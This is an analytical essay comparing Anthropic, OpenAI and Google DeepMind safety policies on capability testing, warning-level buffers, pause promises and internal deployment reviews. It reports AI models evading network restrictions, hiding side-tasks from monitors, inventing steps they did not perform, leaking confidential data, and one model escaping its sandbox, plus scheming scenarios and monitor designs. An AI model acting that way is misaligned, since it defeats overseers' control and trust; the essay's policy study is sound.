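From October 2024 until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for testing in two stages. A preliminary assessment checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a full round of tests, which meant that it had either four times the effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. If neither applied, the policy required no further testing, but the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could order a full round anyway. When a model had tested just below a threshold, the officer could also limit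 further training to less than the usual fourfold increase in effective compute until safeguards were ready.

In a full round, staff had to identify the most likely routes to harm and test a version of the model without its safety training. They also had to informally forecast how much test results would improve before the next round. Ideally the company would finish the tests and decide what to do within about a month of the trigger. Anthropic kept the same triggers in versions 2.1 (March 2025) and 2.2 (May 2025).

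This design uses expert time well, provided that the automated first stage flags the models that need full testing. If the automated tests are too easy, or a capability gain comes from new tools, the first stage can miss a dangerous model, which could then go up to six months without a full round of testing.

### Anthropic's risk reports

In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced this schedule with periodic risk reports. A risk report describes the company's models, test results, safeguards and the remaining danger, and explains whether the benefits justify that danger. Anthropic promised to publish one every three to six months. The reports don't follow the release schedule, but new models still come with system cards.

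The change moved the fixed dates from testing to publication. Anthropic still has to test its models to write the reports, but no stated growth in compute now obliges it to start. What happens between reports depends on the company's own judgment of how much a new model adds. Under version 3.0, two events required an extra discussion of a model's risks:

- the public release of a model that Anthropic found significantly more capable than those in the latest report
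- a finding that a model in internal use could pose significant risks beyond those of the public models, in which case the discussion was due within 30 days

Any internal model that Anthropic used for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically counted as posing such risks.

The 30 days start when Anthropic makes its finding, which may be some time after staff begin using the model. If Anthropic had made the finding for Mythos Preview on the day of wide staff access, the discussion would have been due by 26 March, 12 days before the system card appeared. The system card's date is not evidence of a breach, because a later finding would have moved the deadline. Anthropic is also required only to publish an analysis, and staff may already have used the model for weeks by then.

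Anthropic revised the policy four times in the next five months. The July version, 3.4, keeps the three-to-six-month cycle but adds a coverage date, up to 30 days before publication, and requires the report to be complete only up to that date. Anthropic explained that it wants the reports to be more thorough than system cards and to remain useful for several months, which is difficult if they have to include last-minute developments.

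The coverage date adds a month to the longest possible gap. A model that goes into internal use the day after the coverage date is left out of that report, which may appear 30 days later, and the next report may take another six months. Unless Anthropic finds that the model needs a separate analysis, about seven months can pass before a report covers it.

By version 3.4, Anthropic had also narrowed the rule for internal models. Version 3.0 covered risks from any of its capability thresholds, including those for chemical and biological weapons. The July version covers only automated research and high-stakes misalignment, the danger that a widely trusted AI system could sabotage important work. If a new internal model were much better at helping to make such weapons but no more dangerous in these two respects, Anthropic would not have to analyze it separately until releasing it.

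There is a reasonable argument for this. In 2025, when deciding which attackers its security had to stop, Anthropic argued that the main weapons threat came from many people using a model without safeguards, more probably through a jailbreak than through theft. By that reasoning, a few thousand employees pose a much smaller risk. The argument is weaker if someone steals the weights of a model far ahead of anything public, and nobody outside the company would know that such a model existed.

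Anthropic's experts draft each report, colleagues look for weaknesses, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to oversee the company. Any outside reviewers the company has engaged get the report within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment publicly. Their comments may therefore arrive more than two months after the coverage date, when the company may already be using a newer model. In each report, Anthropic must also look back at any decisions to start using such models internally that it has made since the last report, and say whether they still seem reasonable.

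### OpenAI's tests during training

OpenAI's written rules in 2026 still centre on deployment. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, a model goes through automated tests before deployment. If the results suggest it may have reached a new level of risk, OpenAI can bring in experts and slower outside tests. Assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", but the framework doesn't specify what would make it compulsory during development. The framework covers internally used models in only some cases, and only for the risk that they get round human oversight.

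To follow its own policy, OpenAI has to test models while it is still developing them. Its *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a few days of internal tests on a model called Astra showed large advances in coding and hacking. On 6 August 2026, after also considering expert assessments, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability, and it announced this the next day. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that the model met the threshold.

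A rule tied to release would have allowed OpenAI to find this out later, after more training and internal use. Because it tested early, OpenAI could immediately extend its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in some training and stricter isolation of the computers on which models run code. OpenAI took these measures in response to both the test results and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It had begun tightening controls immediately after the incident.

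The new monitoring runs continuously, unlike any trigger in the older policies. Detectors check a model's internal activity at each step as it produces text, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity appearing in this system. The company requires the monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools. It estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

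Monitoring of this kind works best alongside tests. It can catch a model doing something dangerous between two tests, but it can't replace them, because a model may have a dangerous skill that it never shows in ordinary training.

OpenAI said in August that it would revise the *Preparedness Framework* to combine safeguards for training and deployment. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out three stages: containing models in isolated environments during research, testing their alignment and monitoring them closely during internal use, and protecting against misuse once outsiders have access. Alignment tests therefore apply to internal use as well as release. A model that behaves well can still help an employee or a thief do harm, so alignment tests don't settle when to test for dangerous capabilities.

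### The arguments over looser rules

Anthropic gave two main reasons for version 3.0. One was competition, since a careful company that pauses alone may lose its chance to do useful safety research. The other was that nobody can yet specify far in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections will then be enough. Anthropic therefore prefers to require a strong argument for safety and leave the method open.

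Competition is a reason to avoid a unilateral promise to stop. It is a much weaker reason to drop a promise to test, because a company can test on a fixed schedule while it continues training. Uncertainty about methods is a better reason for flexibility, but it applies to the content of the tests more than to their dates. Anthropic could have kept a fourfold trigger and let its staff choose the tests.

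Effective compute had become a poor guide to capability, which could justify dropping the compute trigger. Its definition left out post-training, which had become a major source of gains. A trigger based on a broad index such as the AECI would include those gains, but it could still miss a jump in one dangerous skill.

Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He considers flexibility the new policy's basic design principle, so he pays less attention to its exact wording than he normally would. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change published on the day of the announcement, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy. Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did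 not make similar ones. The post concedes that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself in advance.

Both accounts can be true, since the company had reserved the right to change its promises and people had still made plans around them. GovAI thinks it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. It welcomes the risk reports for increasing transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. It also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering anything comparable in return.

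OpenAI's 2025 rewrite drew more specific objections. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the document gives no details of the capability tests and does not yet specify the responses to Critical capability. The second gap became more important in 2026, when Astra reached that level while OpenAI was still moving much of its research onto more secure systems. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects to the loss of the Low and Medium levels. Every new model would be at least Medium by then, so these levels no longer triggered anything, but they still helped people describe how dangerous a model was. They could also help with scheduling, since a model most of the way from Medium to High is a reason to test its successor early.

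Numerical rules also let people tell when a company has broken them. Anthropic could report in 2024 that it was three days late because its policy said three months. The July 2026 policy still sets dates for reports, and Anthropic commissions a roughly yearly outside review that can check whether it met them. But the duty to analyse a new model between reports depends on whether Anthropic finds it "significantly more capable", and a reviewer would find it much harder to say when Anthropic should have reached that conclusion.

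## Setting the warning level far enough below the threshold

Frequent testing helps a company detect improvements in a model early, but safeguards still take time to build. If the company starts building them only when a model reaches the capability threshold, they will be late by the full safeguard lead time, however good its testing schedule. The company therefore needs a lower warning level at which to start this work, and the safety buffer between that level and the threshold has to be wide enough to cover any capability gains that could occur before the safeguards are ready.

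### How wide the buffer has to be

A company should plan for the unlucky case in which a model scores just below the warning level, so nobody acts. Capability then keeps growing until the next round of tests begins, and grows further during the tests, which measure the model as it was on the first day. The company starts building safeguards only when the results arrive, and capability grows during that work too.

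Time horizons grow by doubling, so it is easiest to count the buffer in doublings:

B ≥ max(I/D, S) + E/D + L/D

- B is the safety buffer, in doublings of the time horizon.
- I is the number of months from the start of one round of tests to the start of the next.
- D is the doubling time in months.
- S is the largest single step the company expects between two tests, in doublings.
- E is the number of months a round of tests takes.
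- L is the safeguard lead time in months.

The term max(I/D, S) is the larger of the ordinary growth between two tests (I/D) and one whole step (S). If the threshold is a horizon of H hours, the warning level can be at most H / 2^B hours.

Suppose a company sets its threshold at a 40-hour time horizon. It tests every three months, a round of tests takes one month, and the safeguards take four months to build. The buffer then has to cover eight months of growth. If horizons double every seven months, eight months is 1.14 doublings, and the warning level is about 18 hours. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, it is 2.22 doublings, and the warning level falls to about 8.6 hours. The table shows the timeline for a model that scores just below the warning level on 1 January.

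| Date | Event | Horizon if it doubles every 7 months | Horizon if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Test result just below the warning level | 18.1 hours | 8.6 hours |
| 1 April | Next tests begin | 24.4 hours | 15.3 hours |
| 1 May | Results arrive and work on safeguards starts | 26.9 hours | 18.5 hours |
| 1 September | Safeguards ready | 40 hours | 40 hours |

Both columns are based on smooth growth. If one step can bring six months' worth of progress at once, as Claude Mythos Preview did on Anthropic's index, six months replaces three in the first term and the buffer has to cover eleven months. At the faster pace, the warning level then drops to about 4.8 hours.

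Even that warning level may be too high, because the inequality assumes that a step is ordinary growth arriving all at once, followed by more ordinary growth. If a second step of the same size arrived during the five months of testing and building, the warning level would have to be about 4 hours. If the first step came on top of three months of ordinary growth instead of replacing it, the level would have to be 2.7 hours. Nobody has enough data on steps to choose between these assumptions with much confidence.

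When steps are large, more frequent testing doesn't help much. Monthly tests would raise the warning level from 8.6 to 12.6 hours under smooth growth, but would leave it at 4.8 if the six-month step arrived between two tests. Cutting the lead time from four months to one would raise it to 8.6 even with the step. A company worried about large steps should therefore focus on partly building its safeguards in advance, unless it can test checkpoints often enough during training to detect a step partway through.

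Measurement error also uses up some of the buffer. The upper end of METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was about two doublings above the central estimate, which is nearly the whole buffer in the 8.6-hour case. The cautious approach is to compare the upper end of the interval, rather than the central estimate, with the warning level. One advantage of a low warning level is that METR's older tests could still measure horizons of 5 or 9 hours reasonably well when they could no longer measure 40 hours.

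By November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on METR's newer tests. A company with such a model and this invented threshold would already have passed every warning level listed above, and at the recent pace it would be about two months from the threshold. It would have needed to start work on the safeguards long before.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic used similar reasoning in its first policy, in September 2023, but measured the buffer in effective compute. It explained that models come in discrete sizes and are hard to test partway through training, so a company can accidentally overshoot a threshold. It promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute and aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that training could continue safely during the tests.

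Testing at every fourfold increase in effective compute leaves a factor of 1.5 of the sixfold margin for running the tests and putting safeguards in place. If effective compute grows smoothly at tenfold a year, that gives about two months, one for the tests and one for the safeguards. A large training run leaves less time. The hypothetical run in the previous section reaches ten times the effective compute of the last tested model in 100 days. If that last model was just below the warning level, the fourfold test starts on day 40 and the new model crosses the threshold, at sixfold, on day 60. The tests take a month, so their results arrive on day 70, ten days after the crossing.

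The buffer was small because Anthropic had promised to pause training and investigate if a test set off the warning before the next safeguards were in place. If the company found that the model had already passed the threshold, it would immediately lock down access to the weights, and senior executives would decide whether the danger justified deleting them.

In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure, saying that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict precisely how much buffer it needed. That is a fair description of the science, but uncertainty about the right buffer is normally a reason to widen it. Anthropic replaced the number with a requirement to show that a model was far enough below each threshold. If it could not, it would treat the model as having crossed that threshold. A footnote in the new policy added some headroom for a danger that the inequality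 above leaves out. Someone might steal a model, or fine-tune it through one of Anthropic's own products, and make it more capable in the months after it passed its tests. Anthropic called such effects very difficult to estimate.

For automated AI research, the policy kept a warning level, which a model would reach when it could do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take people two to eight hours. At that point, Anthropic aimed to have its next level of security in place or nearly so, and it would begin testing for the full threshold. The warning level in the example is in roughly the same range, although doing "a wide range" of such tasks independently is a stricter standard than succeeding at half of them.

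### What a company gains by waiting

A company can use a smaller buffer if it is willing to pause training. If it pauses when the results arrive, capability doesn't grow during the lead time, and L/D drops out of the inequality. If it pauses when the tests begin, E/D drops out too. With a 40-hour threshold and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the warning levels are as follows.

| What the company does | Warning level, smooth growth | Warning level, one six-month step |
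|---|---|---|
| Continues training throughout | 8.6 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Pauses when the results arrive | 18.5 hours | 10.4 hours |
| Pauses when the tests begin | 22.4 hours | 12.6 hours |

Delaying only the release is a weaker measure. A company that tests its finished model and holds it back until the safeguards are ready needs no buffer to protect the public. But it may have to delay the release by up to four months, and at the recent pace competitors' horizons would more than double in that time.

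Holding back a model that has crossed the threshold does not protect its weights from theft. Only better security, moving the weights to an isolated network, or deleting them would do that. Delay also does not help if staff have been using the model since before it was tested, or if the public already has it and someone finds a way to draw out more ability than the tests did. Under Anthropic's first policy, the company would have stopped offering such a model to new customers and checked existing uses for serious risks. It expected the buffer to make complete withdrawals rare.

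### The cost of false alarms

A lower warning level also causes more false alarms. Moving it from 8.6 hours to 4.8 starts the work three months sooner. If no jump comes, the safeguards are ready three months before anyone needs them, but if one does, the earlier start prevents three months of running the model without safeguards. If the chance of such a jump is one in ten, the lower level is worth having when a month without safeguards is more than nine times as bad as a month of having them early.

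The disruption caused by a premature warning depends on what the warning triggers. In 2023, Anthropic planned to pause training whenever a test set off the warning before the next safeguards were in place. If the test turned out to be too cautious, Anthropic would have to build a new one and revise the policy, with its board's approval, before it continued training. That makes a false alarm very disruptive, and gives people a reason to set the warning level high or to argue that a model hasn't reached it. GovAI describes the same problem at the thresholds themselves. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one, because crossing it could mean costly safeguards or even a pause.

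Setting the warning level far below the threshold is less of a burden if the warning only requires a company to prepare. Some of the burden of Anthropic's safeguards for dangerous models comes from building them and some from switching them on. Anthropic can spread the security work over years, and much of it also protects against ordinary theft. Classifiers, once switched on, add to the computing cost of every conversation they check and sometimes block legitimate users, such as biologists. A company can build and test its classifiers at the warning level and leave them off until a model gets closer to the threshold.

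### Thresholds that nobody can measure

The inequality requires a numerical threshold, but Anthropic's main weapons threshold depends on whether a model helps people "significantly". Staff can score a model on questions about viruses or on planning laboratory work, but nobody knows what score corresponds to significant help.

By early 2026, Anthropic described its position as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic had also supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies end.

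In the inequality, E had become longer than the gap between models. At the recent pace, the horizon more than triples during a six-month trial, and by the end the company has replaced the model being tested. Evidence that the old model was safe helps little in deciding about the new one, although clear evidence that the old model was dangerous would still help.

Without a scale, a company can tie its warning to the tests it has. It might start preparing when a model passes most of the quick tests, when experts can no longer agree that it is safe, or when it clearly outperforms the last model the company was sure about. These signs are cruder than a number and will produce more false alarms. They also don't show how much time is left, so it makes sense for the company to have its safeguards ready early enough that nobody needs to know exactly where the threshold is.

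### The decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic took roughly this approach in May 2025. It calls its sets of protections AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Before May 2025, all its models had run under ASL-2, and ASL-3 was the stricter set that its weapons threshold required. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the threshold to stay under ASL-2, but it had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. After launching it, Anthropic decided to apply ASL-3 to its next most advanced model whether or not tests showed the model needed it. Anthropic wanted the protections ready before they were required and expected to need practice in running them.

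The next model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the weapons-related tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold but could not rule it out, so it released the model under ASL-3 and continued evaluating it, noting that it might go back to ASL-2 if the results allowed. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model launched at the same time, under ASL-2.

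The precaution was manageable because Anthropic had already done most of the work. For users, the main change was a set of classifiers that at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic expected them to mistakenly block some legitimate requests in a narrow range of traffic and to use a moderate amount of extra computing power. It had also added more than 100 security controls internally. Staff who needed access to the model weights now had to get a second person's approval each time, and new limits on outgoing data were meant to make it hard to copy such a large file unnoticed. Security work occupied 5.2% of employees, near the bottom of the 5–10% range the company had thought necessary. In 2026, Anthropic judged that it had managed all this alone and at reasonable cost.

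The case also gives a rare indication of real lead times. Anthropic was already developing the ASL-3 deployment safeguards in October 2024, seven months before it activated them, and had begun work on the security measures by September 2023, twenty months before. Both lead times are much longer than the four months in the example, though they are not minimums, since for most of the period no model was close to the threshold and the company had no reason to hurry. With smooth growth and a doubling time of 3.6 months, a lead time of seven months would put the warning level for a 40-hour threshold at 4.8 hours, and a lead time of twenty months would put it at 24 minutes. A warning level is of little use for safeguards that take that long to develop, and the company has to start work on them years ahead.

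Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticised the company as it launched the model. Anthropic had loosened two of its promises that spring. In March it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each further safety level before reaching the current one. On 14 May it excluded more kinds of insider from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic defended the second change by arguing that theft by a few employees added little to the weapons risk. But narrowing a standard in the same month a company first has to meet it makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the preparation was finished in time.

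### What became of the promise to pause

Preparation worked for ASL-3 because Anthropic knew which safeguards to build and could build them. For cases where it couldn't, the company had committed in 2023 to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build stronger models got ahead of its ability to follow the safety procedures. It had also committed to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause or delay.

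By May 2025 the promise had become more detailed and somewhat more flexible. If a model needed ASL-3 and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could first use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers or switching to a weaker model for dangerous subjects. If those weren't enough, it would withdraw the model from use, and if the security was inadequate, it would delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any new model that became as capable as the one requiring ASL-3 security until that security was in place. Training could continue before the deployment safeguards were ready.

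According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy already allowed the company to loosen its restrictions, but only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe. The second version widened this exception. From then on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection, though it would then press the US government to act.

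In February 2026, version 3.0 removed the general promise to pause. Besides competition, Anthropic cited three ways in which events had differed from its hopes in 2023. First, it had expected crossing a threshold to produce clear evidence of danger that it could use to persuade other companies and governments to act, but the evidence was ambiguous. Second, governments had moved slowly, and the US federal government had turned its attention to competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to build the safeguards for the highest thresholds. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

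This last reason for dropping the promise is the strongest. If nobody can say how long a safeguard will take, L has no upper limit, and no warning level is low enough. The company must then either stop for an unknown time or continue without the safeguard. The reason is much weaker where the safeguards are hard but possible, as those for ASL-3 were. Anthropic says the old policy pushed it to develop its classifiers.

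The current policy, version 3.4, promises a delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors. Both also concern only "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
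- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

A close race with one careless competitor meets neither condition. Anthropic thinks a lone pause would do the most harm in such a race, and the pressure to cut corners is also greatest there. For its main weapons threshold, Anthropic instead promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 whatever others do. Those protections already exist, so the lead time is close to zero as long as they remain adequate.

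Anthropic has since softened the change slightly. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, and in version 3.4 it says it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases its commitments don't cover. This gives some indication of the company's intentions, but nobody could show that it had broken a promise to consider pausing.

GovAI's researchers think this is a real loss. Releasing a model without adequate safeguards would once have openly broken a promise, bringing public scrutiny and perhaps regulation. Pausing would have been a credible sign that Anthropic thought the danger was serious. A risk report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead won't have the same effect. The researchers were still less worried than other critics, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the promise's escape clause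 had always made it conditional. They think Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain level.

Anthropic has replaced the pause with a public roadmap of safety goals, and it grades its own progress. By April 2026 it had met two of the goals by completing an internal report on data retention and launching several ambitious security research projects. Launching a project does not provide the safeguard, but when a protection takes many years to build, starting early is more useful than setting a warning level that leaves too little time to build it.

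### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

OpenAI's rule for its High threshold is in effect a promise to delay the release if the safeguards aren't ready. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, so in principle it can't continue training while it builds them.

In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It paused some training for two weeks and otherwise relied on stricter isolation and wider monitoring, much like the interim measures in Anthropic's 2025 policy.

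Google DeepMind's 2024 framework gave the company more discretion, since it could add other protections, such as more precise tests, instead of pausing. Such tests can show that a warning was false, but they don't protect anyone if it was correct.

| Policy | If the safeguards are not ready |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Pause training or delay release |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Equivalent interim measures, otherwise withdraw the model or delete its weights; pause training of equally capable models until security is ready |
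| Anthropic, July 2026 | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors; otherwise "strongly consider" a pause |
| OpenAI, 2025 | No deployment at High; safeguards also required during development at Critical |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Pause, or add other protections |

A company that hasn't firmly promised to pause should set its warning level as if it won't pause. In the example, that means starting work at 4.8 to 8.6 hours instead of 10.4 to 18.5.

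## Testing a model before the company's own staff use it

A company that keeps training while it builds safeguards has to decide what its staff may do with the new model in the meantime. If it tests only before release, it will miss some of the dangers that arise inside the company.

One risk is that a thief can copy the weights as soon as a useful checkpoint exists. Anyone who has the weights can then remove the safeguards trained into them. If the company first tests the model months after a theft, it can only learn how capable the stolen model is.

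Other dangers come from agents, models that carry out a task largely on their own by running commands and using other software. A customer's agent normally works on the customer's files, but an agent inside an AI company may have access to the training code or to the software meant to monitor the agent. Staff may also use a worse-behaved version than the one the company eventually releases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that nearly all the severe incidents with Mythos Preview involved earlier internal versions.

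The company also uses the model to build its successor. By the release date, the model may have spent weeks writing code and preparing training data for that successor, and withdrawing the model does not undo that work. Some proposed rules would therefore require a company to wait before using a new model for AI research.

### Apollo Research's two scenarios

Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, described how such risks might grow as models improve. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) focused on two scenarios.

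In one scenario, people lose control of a model that is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The company does not realise this and uses the model for AI research, perhaps even in place of its safety researchers. This work gives the model access to more and more resources, which it can use for its own ends without anyone noticing.

In the other scenario, the model may do exactly what the company wants. AI systems speed up the company's research so much that it pulls far ahead of everyone else and accumulates power that outsiders can't see or check. This could disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly.

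Testing a model's behaviour before staff use it might catch a scheming model, but it would not prevent the second scenario, because an obedient model would pass. Preventing that scenario requires outsiders to know what systems the company has. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies share information about the capabilities and safety tests of internal systems with selected government agencies before using them.

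The evidence from 2026 supports only part of the first scenario. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial tests of an agent taking egregious action to gain long-term power. An agent that breaks rules to finish its task is less alarming than one with secret plans, but can still do serious damage.

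### Anthropic's 24-hour review

Before Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic let staff use an early version of a model in the company's coding tools as soon as tests during training suggested that it was ready. In February 2026, Anthropic kept the first usable version of Mythos Preview out of those tools for 24 hours and let only a small group test it.

Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen checks in parallel. They gave the model a week's worth of requests that staff had made to coding agents, and monitored what it did. They also ran an automated audit of its behaviour, including a version in which they suppressed the model's internal awareness of being tested. In other checks, they looked for signs that it was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous skills. Security staff tried to get it to steal its own weights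 or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

The model refused to help with either theft, even under pressure, and the team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. But the team also found that the model was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side-task without a monitor noticing, and that it sometimes invented steps it had not carried out. The team recommended going ahead, and research leaders reviewed the recommendation before Anthropic lifted the block.

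Anthropic later acknowledged that the review had missed the most concerning behaviour, which appeared only once staff were using the model under monitoring. The review had included too few of the long tasks that worried the company most. The small test group had also limited the variety of situations, and the short deadline had focused attention on the most blatant failures.

Some of this behaviour was so rare that a day of testing could hardly have caught it. If a model does something in a share p of its runs, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

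n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The table applies this to rates that Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview and its earlier versions.

| Behaviour | Reported rate | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get round network restrictions during training | About 0.05% of training episodes | About 6,000 |
| Trying to get round restrictions during internal use | Under 0.01% of responses | More than 30,000 |
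| Clear dishonesty during internal use | Under 0.0002% of responses | More than 1.5 million |

These figures assume that the test tasks resemble the staff's real work and that the testers recognise the behaviour whenever it occurs. A company can automate 6,000 short test runs in a day, but 1.5 million long, realistic ones would be very difficult. Waiting a week would help only if the company used the time to run far more long, realistic tests.

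Monitoring therefore continues the test after staff get access. Through this monitoring, Anthropic found that the model very occasionally showed employees confidential information by putting it on web pages that outsiders could open. The company then added filters to prevent this.

Anthropic considered the review worthwhile and said it would repeat it for future models. The review mainly checked for misalignment, so it could not show how much the model would help someone build a weapon. Outsiders learned of the review only from the system card, six weeks after staff started using the model.

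### Checkpoints, waiting times and limits on access

The company first has to choose which checkpoint to test. An early one leaves more time for slow tests, but staff may end up using a stronger version. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran its slowest biology tests, such as trials with human participants, on an earlier checkpoint. It then compared automated test scores to confirm that the released model had similar dangerous abilities. Before internal use, a company can likewise run the slow tests and a rehearsal of the whole review on an early checkpoint, then run the quick tests on the version that staff will get. After its own review, Anthropic concluded that it should have rehearsed on an earlier version to find problems with the tests.

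Staff will also want to use each improved checkpoint as soon as it is ready. Repeating the full review every time would be slow, so the company needs a quick way to tell whether a new version differs enough to need one. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes such a check. When a round of post-training ends, Google DeepMind compares checkpoints with the last fully assessed one, using benchmarks and basic facts such as the model's size and origin.

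Making staff wait for a new model probably reduces their productivity less than it might seem. Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview, but that was relative to having no AI, and they still had Opus 4.6 while they waited. The review took a day, and even a week would have been short compared with the four months that new safeguards took in the earlier example. However, competition makes every delay harder to accept, and the people who lose most from a delay are often those who decide how long it lasts.

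Companies have reason to be careful about who approves a model for internal use. At Anthropic, research leaders made the final check, and they presumably also wanted the model for research. At OpenAI, a group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, and top management decides. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function". Stix and colleagues propose two bodies, an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, to supervise internal use and enforce the rules. Such bodies would help most if they could refuse access without the agreement of the team that wants the model.

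A company can give its staff access to a model in stages. It can start with a small group and no agent tools, then allow agents in isolated environments, and let agents work on security systems or the next model only after a period without serious incidents. Stix and colleagues similarly recommend tiers of access based on what each person needs, possibly with security clearances.

A case at OpenAI in July 2026 shows the value of giving a new model to only a few staff at first. The company had given a limited group of staff a model trained to work on long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model failed in new ways that tests before deployment had missed, so the company paused access and built new tests based on what it had learned. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the model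 had escaped its isolated environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Limited access did not prevent the incident, but it meant that fewer people were relying on the model when OpenAI had to withdraw it.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind require

OpenAI's written requirements before internal use mostly concern misalignment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the 2025 version's attention to this risk during internal use, but objected that it did not specify how sure the company had to be that its safeguards worked. The framework requires other safeguards during development only at Critical, so a model that reached High for biological weapons could go into internal use before its release safeguards were ready. The alignment tests and monitoring that OpenAI described for internal use in November 2026 do not prevent this.

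In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced research skills (Google DeepMind, 2025). Since April 2026, its framework has referred instead to "high-risk internal deployments", meaning employee uses, such as automating AI research or building the company's security systems, that could enable severe harm. If a model reaches a relevant threshold, staff may use it for such work only after the company has judged the remaining risk acceptable.

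One of these thresholds concerns stealth. A model reaches it when it understands its own situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind can't rule out the model seriously undermining human control. The company then assesses the risk periodically, including from internal use, and may add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

For weapons, hacking and manipulation, however, Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse only before outsiders get access, because it believes that background checks and access restrictions adequately limit the risk from its own employees. Anthropic similarly argues that employees account for only a small part of the weapons risk. Security for the weights is a separate requirement that doesn't depend on release.

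| Company | Before or during internal use | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A 24-hour alignment review before wide use, which it intends to repeat | Too short to find rare failures |
| OpenAI | Alignment tests and monitoring; further safeguards if a model reaches Critical | Models at High need no misuse safeguards until deployment |
| Google DeepMind | A risk review before high-risk uses, once a model has reached a relevant threshold | The full capability assessment is due only before the first external release |

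The gap at Google DeepMind matters because the review of internal use depends on the company knowing that a model has reached a threshold. The framework allows earlier testing "as appropriate", and alert thresholds are supposed to warn the company if a model might reach that threshold before its next full assessment. But the only fixed date for that assessment is the first external release, and staff may have been using the model for months by then.

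A model reaches Google DeepMind's lower threshold for AI research once people have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. The company can therefore confirm that a model has reached the threshold only after the model has done the work that the review is supposed to control. To have safeguards in place beforehand, the company has to act on an alert threshold or a forecast.

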